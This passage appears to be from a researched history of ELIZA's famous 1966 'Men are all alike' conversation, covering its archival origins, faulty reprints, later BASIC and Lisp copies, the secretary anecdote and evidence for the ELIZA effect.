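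The Eliza Archaeology project concludes from these versions, and from other hand-edited records, that the published text was "tidied up" and that Weizenbaum probably drew on several conversations. Shrager said in the CoRecursive interview that many of the conversations in the box had been "hand edited by Weizenbaum". Some were handouts for his classes, so he may have edited those for teaching rather than publication. The different versions of the published conversation are stronger evidence, because they show the patient's lines changing over several months.

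Weizenbaum's secretary is the only person anyone has proposed as the typist. She appears in a separate anecdote in the 1976 book, and later writers have often merged her with the young lady. Someone who worked with Weizenbaum in the 1980s told the Eliza Archaeology project that the two were the same woman, and that Weizenbaum had made a joke about her use of the system. The informant was recalling this long after the event and had not witnessed it, and the project found no document to support the account. In August 2024 its members announced that they were almost sure of the secretary's name, but they still need evidence that she typed these lines.

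The project has also considered whether the young lady was a composite or an invention, perhaps even a running joke at MIT. Shrager goes further in a footnote to *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA*, writing that the conversation was "almost certainly constructed for the paper", or at least rebuilt from a real one and heavily cleaned up. He contrasts it with printouts from the sociologist Harold Garfinkel's archive, which record subjects in the Massachusetts General Hospital experiment talking to ELIZA. These are the only other conversations between real people and the original program that he knows of. The footnote does not explain why he is so confident, but the changes between versions fit well with a real conversation having been rebuilt and cleaned up.

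A Los Angeles Times column about the book *Inventing ELIZA* (2026), by Shrager, Berry, Hay and five colleagues, says in passing that the dialogue was "evidently written by Weizenbaum himself". The column, *The very first AI chatbot was released in 1966*, quotes Shrager and co-author Mark Marino on other matters but gives no source or reason for this remark. *Inventing ELIZA* itself leaves open whether the young woman was a real person or Weizenbaum's invention, and how much of the exchange was edited. "Evidently" is too strong for the archival evidence found so far. Weizenbaum very probably revised the patient's lines, but he may have started from something that a real woman typed.

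## How the conversation spread and what it was taken to prove

The January 1966 article set the wording of the conversation. Weizenbaum reprinted it in 1967, still calling it "a typical conversation". In 1976 he reprinted it again near the start of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a book for general readers, but dropped the word "typical". Other people then copied it, changing both the text and how it was described.

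### Reprints and their errors

In *Eliza, Part 1*, the blogger Jimmy Maher misquotes the third reply as "YOU BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". ELIZA's script changes "my" to YOUR wherever it occurs, so the program could not have made this mistake, although it looks like one a crude program would make. A University of Maryland, Baltimore County copy of the 1966 article has "WHAT ELSE COMES TO YOUR MIND" where Weizenbaum's original has "COMES TO MIND". An online scan of Weizenbaum's 1967 article lacks the line in which the patient compares the program to her father, so the program seems to type two replies in a row, though the fault may lie in the scan. Even the Eliza Archaeology project's transcript has an error, "WHAT MAKE YOU THINK".

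Errors in the patient's lines usually matter less. Software Heritage's online exhibition of historic source code misprints "us" in the patient's complaint that men are "always bugging use about something or other", but the program would have given the same reply, since it reacts only to "always". Lapham's Quarterly makes a more misleading change by adding a comma after "aggressive" in input 11. With the comma, the published rules fully explain the reply, so a reader of the reprint would never notice the puzzle that the recovered code solved.

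Descriptions of the conversation have drifted too. The Guardian (2023) labelled the speakers "User" and "Chatbot" but still called the text a "sample exchange". Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* opens with the first lines and the remark that they could have been "a heart-to-heart between friends". Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, goes furthest. It translates two of the patient's lines and their replies into Portuguese, labels the speaker "Paciente" (patient), and presents them as real examples of recorded interactions, although nobody has produced a record of the session. Exame also states that Weizenbaum published ELIZA's code in 1966, but he published only the script that year.

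### The copies people used

For decades nobody could check such claims against the original program, and most people who remember using ELIZA used a copy. Shrager traces the copies to two main sources. The first was Bernie Cosell, a programmer at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a consulting company near MIT. Cosell read the 1966 article while looking for a way to learn Lisp, the language that came to dominate artificial intelligence research, and wrote his own version from the published algorithm and script. BBN later helped build the ARPAnet, the forerunner of the internet, and Cosell's program spread across it along with BBN's Lisp system.

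Cosell's version of ELIZA became the one researchers knew, and for about fifty years many of them believed that Weizenbaum had written ELIZA in Lisp. Maher made the same mistake in his 2011 post, and a reader corrected him. Shrager writes that researchers forgot Weizenbaum's version "almost instantly", but it probably took longer, since the ARPAnet only began in 1969.

The second source was a program in BASIC, the language of early home computers, which the magazine *Creative Computing* published in its July/August 1977 issue. Steve North and Shrager wrote it, and Shrager found the original ELIZA code decades later. North called their version "an inferior imitation of the original". It filled only a couple of printed pages, so hobbyists could type it in by hand, and it ran in 16 kilobytes of memory. The Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80 all came out that year. Shrager thinks the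 program may be the most copied in history, because hundreds of versions descend from it.

Some home versions stayed closer to Weizenbaum's design. According to the *ELIZA manual* for one of them, the disk held the program and the script as separate files. The disk also included an older "original" DOCTOR script, with a warning that it would probably not converse as well.

The BASIC version works much more simply than the original. In The Digital Antiquarian's *Eliza, Part 2*, Maher lists the 35 pieces of text it searches for, in a fixed order of priority. The program takes the first on the list that appears anywhere in the input and discards everything up to that point. It then types a stock reply, often with the rest of the input attached. "Computer" comes last on the list, whereas in DOCTOR it has a rank of 50. The program searches for strings of letters, not whole words, so it finds "yes"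 inside "eyes".

With this list, the BASIC version could not have produced the published conversation. Six of the patient's fifteen inputs contain none of the 35 strings, including all four remarks about her family that triggered DOCTOR's family rule. The program would have answered each of the six with one of its seven noncommittal remarks. "My boyfriend made me come here" would have matched only on "friend", and the program would have discarded the words "my boyfriend" before replying. At "Bullies." it would have typed another noncommittal remark instead of the ending that makes the 1966 conversation memorable.

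In 1966 Weizenbaum worried that "the example will run away with what it is supposed to illustrate". He meant the DOCTOR script, whose psychological subject might distract readers from the general program that ran it. Shrager calls the fear "too prescient", and the copies support this view. Maher observes that people forgot the general system and that ELIZA became the name of a female psychotherapist.

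### A less cooperative speaker

*Creative Computing* printed a sample run with the BASIC program. The user pretends to be an IBM 370, a large and expensive mainframe, and talks down to the small computer running ELIZA, an IMSAI 8080. Maher reprints the run with one change, replacing the IMSAI 8080 with a Tandy. Three of ELIZA's replies begin with the same stock words as replies in the 1966 conversation, so the two users' responses to them can be compared.

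| Stock opening | Ending in 1966 | Ending in the BASIC run |
|---|---|---|
| WHAT WOULD IT MEAN TO YOU IF YOU GOT | SOME HELP | A NEW LINEPRINTER |
| WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM | NOT VERY AGGRESSIVE | A TANDY |
| DOES IT PLEASE YOU TO BELIEVE I AM | AFRAID OF YOU | THE SHRINK |

The patient takes the first question seriously and says that perhaps she could learn to get along with her mother. The mainframe answers with a printer speed, "ABOUT 1800 LPM", which contains nothing the program can use. The patient replies to the second question that the program doesn't argue with her, which keeps the talk on their relationship. The mainframe replies that this is written on the front panel, and the program asks why the mainframe is concerned about "MY FRONT PANEL".

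She doesn't answer the third question. She says instead that her father is afraid of everybody, and the reader connects the two fears. The mainframe returns the question with "DON'T YOU KNOW?" and gets the useless reply "OH, I KNOW?".

The patient also avoids a weakness in the rules. The BASIC version changes "you" to "I" without regard to grammar, so when the mainframe says that it is beginning to wonder about the program, the reply ends "BEGINNING TO WONDER ABOUT I". The 1966 program makes the same change, but the patient types "you" only as the subject of a clause, where "I" is correct. A sentence like "I am afraid of you" would have risked exposing the fault.

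Maher calls the 1966 conversation a "best-case scenario", and he is probably right, as Weizenbaum admitted that the replies quickly got worse when users stepped out of the patient's role. Maher's claim that the magazine's run gives a more honest picture of the average user's experience is less certain. The mainframe's lines are a running joke, and its author had as much reason to provoke bad replies as Weizenbaum had to avoid them. The two programs also differ, so the user's attitude does not explain every difference between the conversations. The three shared openings allow the fairest comparison, and in them the patient makes the program's words sound thoughtful by responding as if they were.

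### The secretary

People often pair the conversation with a story about Weizenbaum's secretary asking him to leave the room so that she could talk to ELIZA alone. Weizenbaum told the story in his 1967 article. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He printed the story right after a different conversation, about headaches and a sore stomach, and did not connect it with "Men are all alike."

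At the time, he took the story as evidence of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. By 1976 he was using it to show something more troubling, that people quickly became emotionally involved with the computer and treated it as human. The details also changed. In a recording that 99% Invisible broadcast, he recalls asking the secretary to his office, sitting her down at the keyboard and looking over her shoulder. A woman who asks for a turn and then for privacy seems drawn to the program, but one whose employer sat her down and read along as she typed had an ordinary reason to want him gone, whatever she thought of the machine. None of these accounts quotes anything she typed.

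In the 1976 book, the young lady's conversation comes only a few pages before the secretary's request, which may be why later writers have treated them as one event. Invention & Technology does so most openly, in a scene where the woman types the published lines as far as "I am unhappy", then turns to "Joe" and asks him to leave. Nobody has shown that the secretary typed those lines, and the scene makes the published conversation look like a private confession.

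David Berry and Sarah Ciston of the Eliza Archaeology project, who wrote its page on the secretary, also think that later writers conflated the two women by accident, but they leave open whether the two were different people. They searched for the secretary's name in Project MAC's lists of administrative and support staff from 1963 to 1967 and marked the people who had stayed throughout, but at first found nothing firm. They later arrived at a name, but withheld it while they discussed how to acknowledge her. Rebecca Roach describes her own archive search in The Conversation's *My search for the mysterious missing secretary who shaped chatbot history*.

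### Gender and the imitation game

Berry and Ciston see a pattern in the omission of women's names. Project MAC's records name the men, and photographs often show them posing beside the hardware, while the women in the ELIZA stories remain "my secretary" and "a young lady". Their interest comes partly from critical code studies, the interpretation of programs as cultural texts. Electronic Book Review's *Reading ELIZA* describes how a working group in that field began the search for the lost code.

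Some scholars who have studied the code also read the opening line through Alan Turing's imitation game. In Turing's first version of the game, an interrogator in another room puts written questions to a man and a woman and tries to tell which is which. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. "Men are all alike." likewise raises the difference between the sexes at the start of a conversation with a machine. These scholars also draw on the philosopher Judith Butler's view that people perform gender through repeated acts. The program takes on the part of a doctor by typing a doctor's lines, much as Shaw's Eliza passes for a lady by changing her speech.

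This is a reasonable reading of the conversation, but there is little sign that Weizenbaum had it in mind. His 1966 article mentions Turing's test but not the man and the woman in it. The program reacted to the word "alike" and would have answered "Women are all alike." in the same way.

### Evidence for the ELIZA effect

Writers now use the conversation mainly to illustrate the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a program with understanding or feeling because of its replies. Weizenbaum described the idea before it had that name, writing in 1976 that short exposure to a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The Eliza Archaeology project quotes definitions from the 1990s but does not identify who first used the term. In 1995 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter defined the effect as people's "susceptibility" to read far more understanding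 than is warranted into words strung together by computers. Sherry Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, described it as a general tendency to treat responsive programs as more intelligent than they are. Neither definition requires anyone to mistake the program for a person.

The published conversation is weak evidence of the ELIZA effect. The patient, if she existed, credits the program with feelings and motives when she tells it that it is afraid of her and is hiding something, but no one recorded whether she believed this. A user playing a patient, as Weizenbaum advised, would say such things without believing them, and he very probably revised her lines.

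The conversation is better evidence about its readers. When Weizenbaum reprinted it in 1967, he hoped readers had found it "smooth and natural", because that would go a long way towards confirming his point about how much people put into a conversation. His argument holds no matter who typed the lines. But it shows that a reader can find sense in a well-chosen transcript, which is different from a user finding understanding in a live program.

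Weizenbaum's evidence about users is mostly anecdotal. He wrote in 1966 that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers. In a 1972 interview with McCorduck, he recalled that many psychiatrists had been "instant converts" who urged him to develop the program for therapy. They may have overrated it, but a psychiatrist could think a program useful without thinking that it understood anyone. According to Smithsonian magazine, John McCarthy, who invented Lisp, argued along these lines when he wrote that using programs as psychotherapists would be moral if it cured people.

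Other witnesses support Weizenbaum only in part. In a passage that Shrager quotes, the Massachusetts General Hospital group wrote that plausible conversations with such machines often led to "dispute over the alleged intelligence of the computer", so some people were impressed and others were not. Weizenbaum's young daughters were among those who were not. Sharon Weizenbaum recalled, in an interview that Invention & Technology quotes, that they used to try to trip ELIZA up.

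*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, 2025) reports a controlled test of the narrower question of whether people take ELIZA for a human. Each interrogator held two five-minute typed conversations at the same time, one with another participant and one with a program, and then decided which partner was human. The participants were undergraduates and people recruited online. The ELIZA in the test was a modern reimplementation, not Weizenbaum's program. Interrogators chose it as the human in 23% of its games, well below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4.5, a language model from OpenAI, reached 73% when Jones and Bergen instructed it to adopt a human persona.

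ELIZA could have scored about 23% without convincing anyone, because interrogators had to choose one partner as the human, and slightly under half of them could have guessed while the rest judged correctly. On the other hand, the interrogators knew that one partner was a machine and were trying to catch it, while Weizenbaum's users had no such reason to look for one. A program that talks like a therapist is also badly suited to passing as an ordinary participant. The result therefore does not show whether Weizenbaum's "some subjects" were many or few. It also leaves the ELIZA effect largely untested, because people can credit a program with understanding while knowing that it is a machine, as the secretary did when, on Weizenbaum's account, she asked for privacy.
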